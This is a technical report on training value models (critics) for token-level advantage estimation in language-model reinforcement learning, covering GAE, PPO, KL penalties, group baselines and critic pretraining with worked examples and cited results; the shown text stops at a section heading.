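# Training value models and critics for token-level advantage estimation in language model reinforcement learning

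## What a critic computes and how advantages are built from it

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a large language model after its initial training on text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns the response a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Actor-critic training uses two networks: the language model being trained, called the actor or policy, and atop-level predictor called the critic or value model. The critic reads a partly written response and predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. Comparing these predictions with one another and with the actual outcome gives each token (the word or word fragment the model produces at each step) its own learning signal, called the advantage.

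A critic is needed because the reward is sparse. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens and receive a single reward at the end, based on whether it is right or wrong. That reward does not identify which step decided the result. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, scores the complete response. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the response with the known answer or running software tests. The definitions below apply to both, but their typical reward structures differ in one way that changes what the critic must predict.

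### Text generation as a series of decisions

Actor-critic methods come from control problems, where an agent observes a state, acts, and arrives in a new state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to apply this setup to text, as a token-level Markov decision process. The state $s_t$, which this report also calls the prefix, is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token $y_t$, which the policy $\pi$ draws from its vocabulary. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the environment adds no randomness. A response of $T$ tokens has the actions $y_0$ to $y_{T-1}$. In the simplest case, the reward $r_t$ is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score $R$ of the whole response.

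The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards. Control problems often weight later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Language model training almost always uses $\gamma = 1$. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward is assigned to the whole response, so a discount would shrink the contribution of early tokens without justification. He expects discounting may matter again for agents that take distinct actions such as tool calls.

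The value of a state is the expected return when the current policy continues from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t\,\right]$$

For a pass-or-fail reward, the value of a prefix is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from it. The same half-finished proof has a higher value under a strong policy than under a weak one, so values change as training proceeds.

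The advantage compares one token with the policy's average choice at the same point. Write $Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)$ for the expected return after choosing $y_t$ in state $s_t$. Then

$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

The second equality holds because $\gamma = 1$ and appending a token is deterministic. With no intermediate reward, the advantage of any token before the last is therefore the change in value it causes. If the chance of success was 60% before a token and 30% after it, the token has an advantage of −0.3.

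Some researchers treat the whole response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, describes its environment as a bandit, meaning a one-action problem, yet its training also used a value function and a per-token penalty. In practice, this view coexists with a token-level one, to which a critic belongs.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

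Training maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ over the policy's weights $\theta$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of this expectation is itself an expectation, which sampled responses can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

When applied directly to a reward of 0 or 1, this formula raises the probability of every token in a correct response, including tokens that didn't help, and makes no update for an incorrect response. The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

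The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return. The subtraction adds a term whose expectation over the next token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\left[b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = b(s_t) \sum_{v} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument needs $b$ to come out of the sum, which it can do only if it does not depend on the token drawn at step $t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove the general version: any function of the states and actions before the current action is a legitimate baseline, however inaccurate.

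For example, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and a single weight controls the choice. The first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is 0.5 for the first token and 0 for the second, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the estimate $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the first token and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ for the second, so the mean is unchanged and the variance is zero.

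The baseline in that case was the value of the state. The cancellation is less exact in real problems, but Schulman and colleagues note that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true value function of a language model is unknown, so the critic is trained to approximate it.

### The network and its loss

Physically, a critic is usually a copy of a language model with one part replaced. A language model turns each prefix into a vector $h_t$ of $d$ numbers, its hidden state, and an output layer converts this vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In a critic a much smaller layer, the value head, converts it into a single number:

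$$V_\phi(s_t) = w^{\top} h_t + b$$

Here $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights, $b$ is a constant offset and $\phi$ stands for all the critic's weights. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so one pass over a finished response yields a prediction for every prefix in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main variations. A small multilayer network sometimes replaces the linear layer, and the critic may share the policy's body or have its own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), whose rewards came from a learned reward model, used fully separate weights for policy and critic because in a shared network the critic's updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

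The standard loss is the squared difference between the prediction at each prefix and the return that followed:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

A single return is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value. If a prefix has a 30% chance of leading to success, each response sampled from it gives a target of either 0 or 1. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average target, so if 30 out of 100 similar prefixes led to success, training moves the critic's prediction towards 0.3. The critic has to generalise across similar prefixes because it almost never sees the same long prefix twice.

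Many implementations also limit how far the prediction can move in one round. They compute the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction clipped to within a fixed distance of the one made when the response was sampled, and keep the larger error. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's summarisation work with a learned reward model, uses a limit of 0.2 and gives the critic's loss a weight of 0.1.

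### From predictions to advantages

With a critic in hand, the simplest advantage estimate replaces the true values in the definition by predicted ones. The result is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

with the value after the last token set to zero. This estimate looks one token ahead and relies on the critic for everything beyond. Using a later prediction in place of observed reward is known as bootstrapping. One could equally wait two tokens, or ten, before turning to the critic, or wait for the end of the response and use only the observed return.

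Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, takes a weighted average of all these choices. The estimate that waits $k$ steps gets a weight proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In a response of finite length, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write it out, the weight left over goes to the estimate that uses the full observed return. The average collapses into a short sum:

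$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first TD error remains. At $\lambda = 1$, with no discount and a single reward at the end, the sum is

$$\left(V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)\right) + \left(V_\phi(s_{t+2}) - V_\phi(s_{t+1})\right) + \dots + \left(R - V_\phi(s_{T-1})\right) = R - V_\phi(s_t)$$

The intermediate predictions each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The critic then serves only as a baseline.

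For example, suppose a four-token response earns a final reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the successive tokens. The TD errors are 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For λ = 0.5, the advantages are easiest to compute backwards, by adding half of the next token's advantage to each TD error. The fourth token gets 0.2, the third 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the second −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and the first 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for the same response and predictions with a final reward of 0.

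| Token | Critic's value before it | TD error (λ = 0), reward 1 | λ = 0.5, reward 1 | λ = 1, reward 1 | λ = 0.5, reward 0 | λ = 1, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The second token shows the effect of λ most clearly. The critic's predicted chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after this token, which suggests it was a mistake, so its advantage at λ = 0 is −0.3. At λ = 1 the drop has no effect, and the advantage is 0.4 because the response eventually succeeded. At λ = 0.5 the drop and the eventual success happen to cancel, so the advantage is 0.

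Variance is how much the estimate depends on chance after the token. At λ = 1, the change from success to failure moves every advantage by 1. At λ = 0.5, it moves the first token's advantage by 0.125, the second's by 0.25 and the third's by 0.5. The lower λ makes early tokens' advantages depend less on much later events, so fewer samples are enough for a steady estimate.

Lowering λ also introduces bias, an error that more samples cannot remove. Suppose the critic's 0.3 is wrong and the true value at that point is 0.6, so the second token did no harm. With the correct value, the advantages at λ = 0.5 would be 0.175, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.2, instead of the 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2 in the table. The critic's error therefore gives the first two tokens too little credit and the third too much. At λ = 1, correcting the value changes only the third token's advantage, from 0.7 to 0.4. The error does no harm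 on average there, because the prediction depends only on the prefix before the third token and so is a valid baseline for that token. At λ = 0.5, the same prediction also enters the advantage of the second token, which is part of that prefix. A different second token would have led to a different prefix and a different error, so the errors are not guaranteed to average out.

Schulman and colleagues give the general rule that λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount below 1 causes it even with a perfect critic. The amount of bootstrapping at a given λ also depends on response length. The N+ reproduction used λ = 0.95 on summaries of 53 tokens, so the final score enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, about 7%, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) advise against low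 λ for language models and set it to 1 throughout their training on verifiable rewards. Other recent systems use different λ values for the critic and the policy, or raise λ for longer responses.

### How the policy uses the advantages

Most critics for language models work inside Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Sampling responses is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the gap with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

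$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. The third token of the example has an advantage of 0.7 at λ = 1, so the objective rises with the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, and beyond that the gradient is zero. If other updates had instead lowered the probability to 0.7 of its old value, the minimum would select the unclipped term and the gradient would still push the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favors. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

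Many implementations also shift and scale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before this step. A small positive advantage can then become negative, because each token's advantage is now measured relative to the rest of the batch.

### Per-token penalties in preference-based training

A policy that optimises a learned reward model tends to drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable. RLHF systems therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally its own starting point. The charge is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the common form, in which each token carries its own share and the reward model's score is added at the last token:

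$$r_t = -\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\right) + \begin{cases} R & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and 0.05 is a typical value. In one completion logged in the N+ reproduction, the end-of-text token has a reward of 4.50, which is the reward model's score. The reward at every other token is only a small KL term.

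Returns now differ by position. If the four tokens in the example have penalties of 0.02, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, and the score at the end is 1, the returns are 0.84, 0.86, 0.96 and 0.99, because each return subtracts only the penalties from its own position onward. A critic trained on these returns predicts the final score minus the remaining drift penalties, which requires predicting how far the policy will stray from the reference model.

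With a purely terminal reward and no discount, the return from any state equals the final reward, so every position in a response has the same target. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points this out for verifiable rewards and attributes the return's variance solely to the randomness of the tokens still to be written. All 5,000 prefixes of a correct 5,000-token solution are labeled 1, including any that end after a serious error but before the policy corrected it. The critic can learn that such a prefix was at risk of failing only by comparison with other responses. Equal targets are usual in training on verifiable rewards, where many systems have dropped the KL penalty, according to Lambert. Others move the penalty from the reward to the policy's loss, which also keeps the critic's targets equal.

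### The group baseline, the Monte Carlo value and explained variance

The main alternative to a critic is the group baseline. The policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the value estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group from each reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) averages only the other $K-1$ responses, which makes the baseline independent of the response being scored. Venkatraman and colleagues show that without the division, the two methods' advantages differ only by the constant factor $(K-1)/K$. Both baselines estimate the value of the prompt alone, so all tokens of a response share one advantage. If half the responses in the example's group had succeeded, each of the example's four tokens would receive an advantage of 0.5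 (or 1 after division by the standard deviation). If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

To find out whether a critic is right about a particular prefix, researchers compare it with a Monte Carlo value. They feed the prefix back to the policy, sample $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and average the rewards:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

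Sampling continuations from an intermediate state is easy with text because re-entering the tokens restores the state, whereas most simulators of physical tasks can restart only from the beginning. Kazemnejad and colleagues replace the critic with the average outcome of these continuations when training on mathematics problems with checked answers. For a prefix with a true success rate of one half, an average over 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, which is too large to detect the effect of most single tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that re-entered text does not always reproduce the exact internal state of the original generation, so the average is unbiased only for the sampling procedure actually used.

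Explained variance is cheaper, because it needs nothing beyond the training batch. It is the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V_\phi(s))}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the critic predicted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The returns have a variance of 0.25 and the prediction errors a variance of 0.10, so explained variance is 0.6. At zero the critic is no better than a constant guess, and below zero its predictions add more noise than they remove. Pan and colleagues show why zero is the dividing line. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, and $N$ the variance from chance events after the state. If the critic's errors are independent of those events, then

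$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}$$

The sign depends only on whether the critic's errors are smaller than the real differences it should capture. A perfect critic has $P_A = 0$ but still scores below 1 on this measure whenever outcomes depend on luck, so a low score can reflect an unpredictable task. Because constant offsets don't affect variance, a critic whose predictions are all 0.3 too high gets the same score as a correct one.

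### A short history

The first work on learning from human preferences brought critics to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied PPO to a language model with a learned reward and a KL penalty. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation used a separate critic initialised from the reward model's weights, and InstructGPT did the same in 2022.

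Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 reasoning model trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards, citing memory use, simpler code and unreliable value estimates. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also attribute the shift largely to memory use, because a standard PPO setup holds four models (policy, critic, reward model and reference model) and trains two of them at once.

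Critics began to return the same year, in systems such as Open-Reasoner-Zero and VAPO, and several more followed in 2026. Their early gains over group baselines were not always large. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) ran GRPO and VC-PPO, a version of PPO with a pretrained critic, three times each on verifiable mathematics. Across six benchmarks, GRPO averaged 49.96% and VC-PPO averaged 50.85%.

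## Starting weights and pretraining of the critic

A critic's value head is new, but the rest of the network starts from the weights of an existing language model. The accuracy of the first advantage estimates depends on which model is used and on any training the critic receives before the policy starts to change. Common starting points are a reward model, the supervised policy and the base model.

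A critic can start from a reward model, which maps text to a single number. In preference-based training, that number is on roughly the same scale as the returns the critic must predict. However, the reward model was trained to score only finished responses, and its scores do not depend on which policy will write the rest of a partial response. A critic can also start from the supervised policy, which is the language model after fine-tuning on example responses. This model was trained on the kind of text the critic will read, but its new value head starts from random or near-zero weights, so its first predictions are unrelated to reward. A base model with a new head has the same problem and also has not been trained on the response format. Some reasoning systems start reinforcement learning directly from a base model, in which case the critic and the policy share that starting point.

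*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* follows OpenAI's early convention of starting the critic from the reward model, arguing that this improves the first gradients the policy receives. Direct comparisons, all with learned preference rewards, give at most modest support for the convention. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), starting the critic from the reward model or from the supervised policy led to similar results. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) found that a critic started from the reward model had a higher loss at first, but a lower loss after about 20 iterations, and led to higher rewards. Both projects also trained the critic alone before updating the policy, for 50 iterations in InternLM2's case. In the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments, training was steadier with this step.

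### How a reward model's scores can shorten responses

Starting the critic from a reward model caused much more trouble on long reasoning tasks. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with PPO and λ = 0.95. An automatic verifier checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The reward did not obviously favor short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

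The problem arises because the reward model's training applies a loss only at the end token. Scores at earlier positions are left unconstrained, and they tend to be low because the text is incomplete. The N+ reproduction gives the scores for one summary written by a one-billion-parameter model. They lie between about −4 and −7 at the beginning and reach 0.65 at the end token. A critic copied from this reward model would start with these scores as its values. The table shows the advantages such a critic would produce, computed from the scores around the last four tokens without the KL penalty.

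| Token | Critic's value before it | TD error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | 0.70 | 4.91 |
| alone | −3.93 | 2.10 | 4.44 |
| ? | −1.83 | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| end token | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Every advantage is positive, and the earliest is the largest, although there is no sign that "me" was an especially good choice. The values rise only because the text is nearing completion. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in their reasoning runs, where values rose along the response and earlier tokens had more positively biased advantages.

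They conclude that this bias favors short responses, but do not fully explain why. A positive error shared by every possible next token would do no harm on average, because it would act as a baseline. But the end token's advantage is the reward minus the current value, with no later prediction involved, so stopping at a prefix with a very low value looks like a success.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A full response takes 1,000 tokens and is correct half the time, so its expected reward is 0, while stopping near the beginning always gives a wrong answer. Suppose also that a critic copied from a reward model predicts −4 at the start and that its predictions rise evenly by 0.003 per token, to −1 at the end. Stopping near the beginning then has an advantage of −1 − (−4) = 3. At λ = 0.95, continuing has an advantage of only about 0.003 / (1 − 0.95)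 = 0.06, because GAE gives almost no weight to events hundreds of tokens away.

| Critic | λ | Advantage of stopping early | Average advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reward model | 0.95 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Copied from the reward model | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | −1 | 0 |

Continuing is actually better than stopping by 1. At λ = 0.95, the copied critic reverses this order, so the policy learns to stop. Responses get shorter, which leaves less room for reasoning and lowers accuracy. At λ = 1, the copied critic ranks the two choices correctly because the error in the starting value affects both equally. Its advantages are still large and noisy. The advantage of continuing is 5 when the answer is right and 3 when it is wrong, instead of 1 and −1.

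The early RLHF systems started from the same kind of critic but did not collapse this way. Their responses were short, and they used a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, whereas Yuan and colleagues used none. These differences probably gave training time to correct the earlier critics before the policy had moved far.

### Pretraining on a fixed policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, which they call value pretraining, is part of their method VC-PPO. It has four steps:

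1. Freeze the policy, for example the supervised model, and keep sampling responses from it.
2. Train the critic to predict the Monte Carlo return at every prefix. The target then contains none of the critic's own predictions.
3. Continue until the value loss is low and explained variance is high.
4. Save the critic and load it at the start of later runs.

In the paper's original wording, the third step requires both the loss and the explained variance to reach "sufficiently low values". A good critic does have a low loss, but its explained variance should be high.

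During pretraining the value loss fell quickly and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast part as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow part as learning which tokens improve the chance of success. A short warm-up may only adjust the critic to the range of the rewards.

Other projects track a ranking measure as well. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes an offline warm-up of 501 critic updates in two phases, monitored by validation loss, explained variance and AUC. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The loss is still necessary because adding the same constant to every prediction changes neither explained variance nor AUC. A critic can learn to rank responses well early in training. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic for mathematics with checked answers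 began with an explained variance of −32 and reached about 0.55 over 800 PPO steps. On responses from an early policy, its AUC was already 0.91 at step 200 and rose only to 0.94 by step 800.

### What pretraining achieved in VC-PPO

VC-PPO combines value pretraining with decoupled GAE, which uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy. The headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the baseline used an 8,000-token context and the best VC-PPO run used 16,000. The table lists the scores for each setting and gives the best run as 48.8.

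| Method | AIME, 8,000-token context | AIME, 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

With context length held fixed, VC-PPO scored 36.3 points higher than PPO and 6.1 points higher than GRPO. Most of the gain over PPO therefore comes from fixing a failure that GRPO doesn't have. The gain over GRPO was also mostly confined to AIME, which the training data mainly targeted. In the longer setting, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GRPO scored 49.4.

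The ablation does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Adding pretraining without decoupled GAE raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 29.4. But its AIME and GPQA scores match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, whereas the PPO baseline used 0.95. If the two runs have the same configuration, the change in λ may account for part of the 23.8-point gain. Output length stopped collapsing once the critic was pretrained, which supports the diagnosis more directly. VAPO, a later system built on VC-PPO, scored 60 on AIME with value pretraining and 11 without it.

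Longer pretraining did not always help. Yuan and colleagues started policy training from critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps and compared the policies after 100 steps of policy training. The AIME scores were 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, and they suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop at 150 steps. The other two benchmarks show little sign of harm from the longer pretraining. Between 100 and 150 steps, GPQA went from 48.5 to 48.4 and a programming benchmark from 8.6 to 8.9. The evidence against too little pretraining is stronger, because the 50-step critic led to the lowest score on all three benchmarks.

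### Pretraining data and the new value head

A fixed initial policy may not produce the kinds of responses the critic will later need to evaluate. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with a 35-billion-parameter model and verifiable rewards. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for the policy after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses can therefore learn that very long responses are usually wrong, which stops being true as the policy improves.

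Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on responses from policies of different strengths and a second on responses from the initial policy alone. The first critic had higher explained variance early in policy training, but the gap narrowed as the second learned from new responses. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the first critic averaged 80.78 across seven benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second averaged 79.86. The first critic was also pretrained on far more data, 7.08 billion response tokens against 0.74 billion, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Mixing policies also has a drawback in principle, because the critic no longer learns the value of a prefix under the initial policy.

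A separate problem is that the new value head's gradient is much larger than the gradient passed back to the rest of the network. If the prediction is $w^{\top}h_t$ and its error is $e_t$, then for half the squared error the head's gradient is $e_t h_t$ and the gradient passed back is $e_t w$. The first is larger because the hidden state $h_t$ is large and the new weights $w$ are small. In Shen and colleagues' first ten updates, a head with 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm.

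Training code usually clips gradients by shrinking the whole gradient when its combined norm exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the value head weakens the update to the rest of the network. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final value loss was 0.20 in both cases. Lowering the standard deviation of the head's initial weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005 had a clearer effect, reducing the loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Small initial weights mainly prevent extreme early predictions, and pretraining removes most of the remaining difference.

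### Cold and warm critics in agent training

Agents that use tools produce long trajectories that take a lot of compute to generate, so training on poor advantages is wasteful. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, with rewards from automatic tests. To warm up the critic, they trained it together with the policy for one pass over about 15,000 tasks, whereas Yuan and colleagues froze the policy. They then kept only the critic and used it to start the main run.

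Without warm-up, explained variance began at −33.6, which means the variance of the prediction errors was 34.6 times that of the returns. It was negative at 30 of 58 logged steps. With warm-up, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

The two runs also differed in their tasks, their rewards and a technique for keeping the model's internal routing consistent. The reward difference alone could affect explained variance. The cold run used a pass-or-fail reward, while the warm run used the number of tests passed, divided by 20. Tasks had different numbers of tests, with a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35, so a critic could predict part of the variation in reward from the task alone. The comparison shows how bad a cold critic can be, but it does not measure how much warm-up improved the policy.

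Yang and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that training a useful critic sooner may not improve the policy. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher critic learning rate moved the first positive explained variance from step 50 to step 30, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and the reward were limiting progress. The policies in these experiments often received the same zero reward on hard tasks, and predicting that reward more accurately did not give them anything to learn from.

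Starting without a critic warm-up can also damage the policy directly when the policy and critic share weights. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a tool-using model whose critic was a small head on the policy network, with rewards based on the final answer. Without warm-up, a seven-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The critic's calibration error, the average gap between its predicted and observed success rates, was 0.238 without warm-up and 0.043 with it.

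### When pretraining matters less

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found no benefit from critic warm-up in a small test with verifiable rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, updating both the policy and the critic from the first iteration.

Several features of this test make a cold start less harmful than in Yuan and colleagues' runs. The initial recipe used λ = 1, so an inaccurate critic would add noise to the policy's gradient but not bias it. The critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, compared with two times in VC-PPO, so the critic could catch up sooner. The run was also long for such a small dataset. Its 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses amount to about 1,050 attempts per problem, which makes a slow start matter little. Qi and colleagues did not extend the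 finding to larger datasets, because all the critic-based methods in their larger experiments had 15 iterations of critic warm-up.

Another approach is to train the policy without the critic's predictions until they are usable. Pan and colleagues tested this on language models playing two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, with rewards from the games. For the first 50 or 25 steps, they replaced the critic's predictions with the batch's average return while the critic continued to learn. This improved on ordinary PPO, as did training only the critic for the first 200 steps. The similar benefit suggests that what mainly helped was keeping the critic's noisy early predictions out of the policy's updates, and that a separate pretraining stage was only one way to do so.

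Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, developed this idea for reasoning and tool use with verifiable rewards. They began from SAO, a method that trains on one response per prompt and depends on a large critic pretraining run whose model is not public. They reproduced SAO without that pretraining, starting the critic from the policy's weights and giving it only ten warm-up steps. When policy updates began, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use. It reached zero around step 30 on mathematics and step 36 on tool use. At step 100, the reproduction trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on mathematics and 6.0 on tool use, averaged over three years of AIME problems.

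Li2SAO avoids relying on an untrained critic by starting with eight responses per prompt. During this phase, the policy learns from GRPO's group advantages, while the critic learns to predict each response's return minus the group average. If six of eight responses succeed, for example, the targets are 0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure. Subtracting the average removes the difficulty of the prompt, so the critic cannot lower its loss by recognising easy problems. The loss skips the opening tokens that a response shares with responses that had a different outcome, because those tokens contain no evidence of which response will succeed. An additional loss encourages the critic to score successful endings above failed ones.

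Training switches permanently to one response per prompt and GAE once the critic meets two conditions for ten consecutive steps: its explained variance on the centred returns exceeds 0.2, and it ranks more than 65% of success–failure pairs correctly. The switch happens no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150. After the switch, the critic predicts ordinary returns, so it must also learn how difficult each prompt is.

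| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | Tool use, step 100 | Tool use, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| SAO reproduction without pretraining | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

The early gains on mathematics are large, but a cold critic may not explain all of them. In the reproduction without pretraining, accuracy began to fall behind GRPO only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Starting with groups may therefore help in ways other than avoiding bad predictions. Bai and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model and could not compare Li2SAO with SAO's pretrained critic, so it is unclear whether starting with groups can fully replace large-scale pretraining.

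## Value targets and the λ parameter over long responses

A pretrained critic begins policy training with reasonable predictions, but λ then determines what the critic learns from and how much of the final reward reaches each token. At the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 7% at the first token of a 53-token summary, but this weight soon becomes negligible in longer responses. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight at a distance of 100 tokens as $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. At 1,000 tokens, it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

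The λ setting of 0.95 comes from control problems. Yuan and colleagues point out that simulated robot tasks and Atari games give rewards throughout an episode, so the total varies widely and a lower λ helps reduce the noise. A verifier gives each response a single bounded reward. If that reward is 0 or 1, its variance cannot exceed 0.25, however long the response is.

### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

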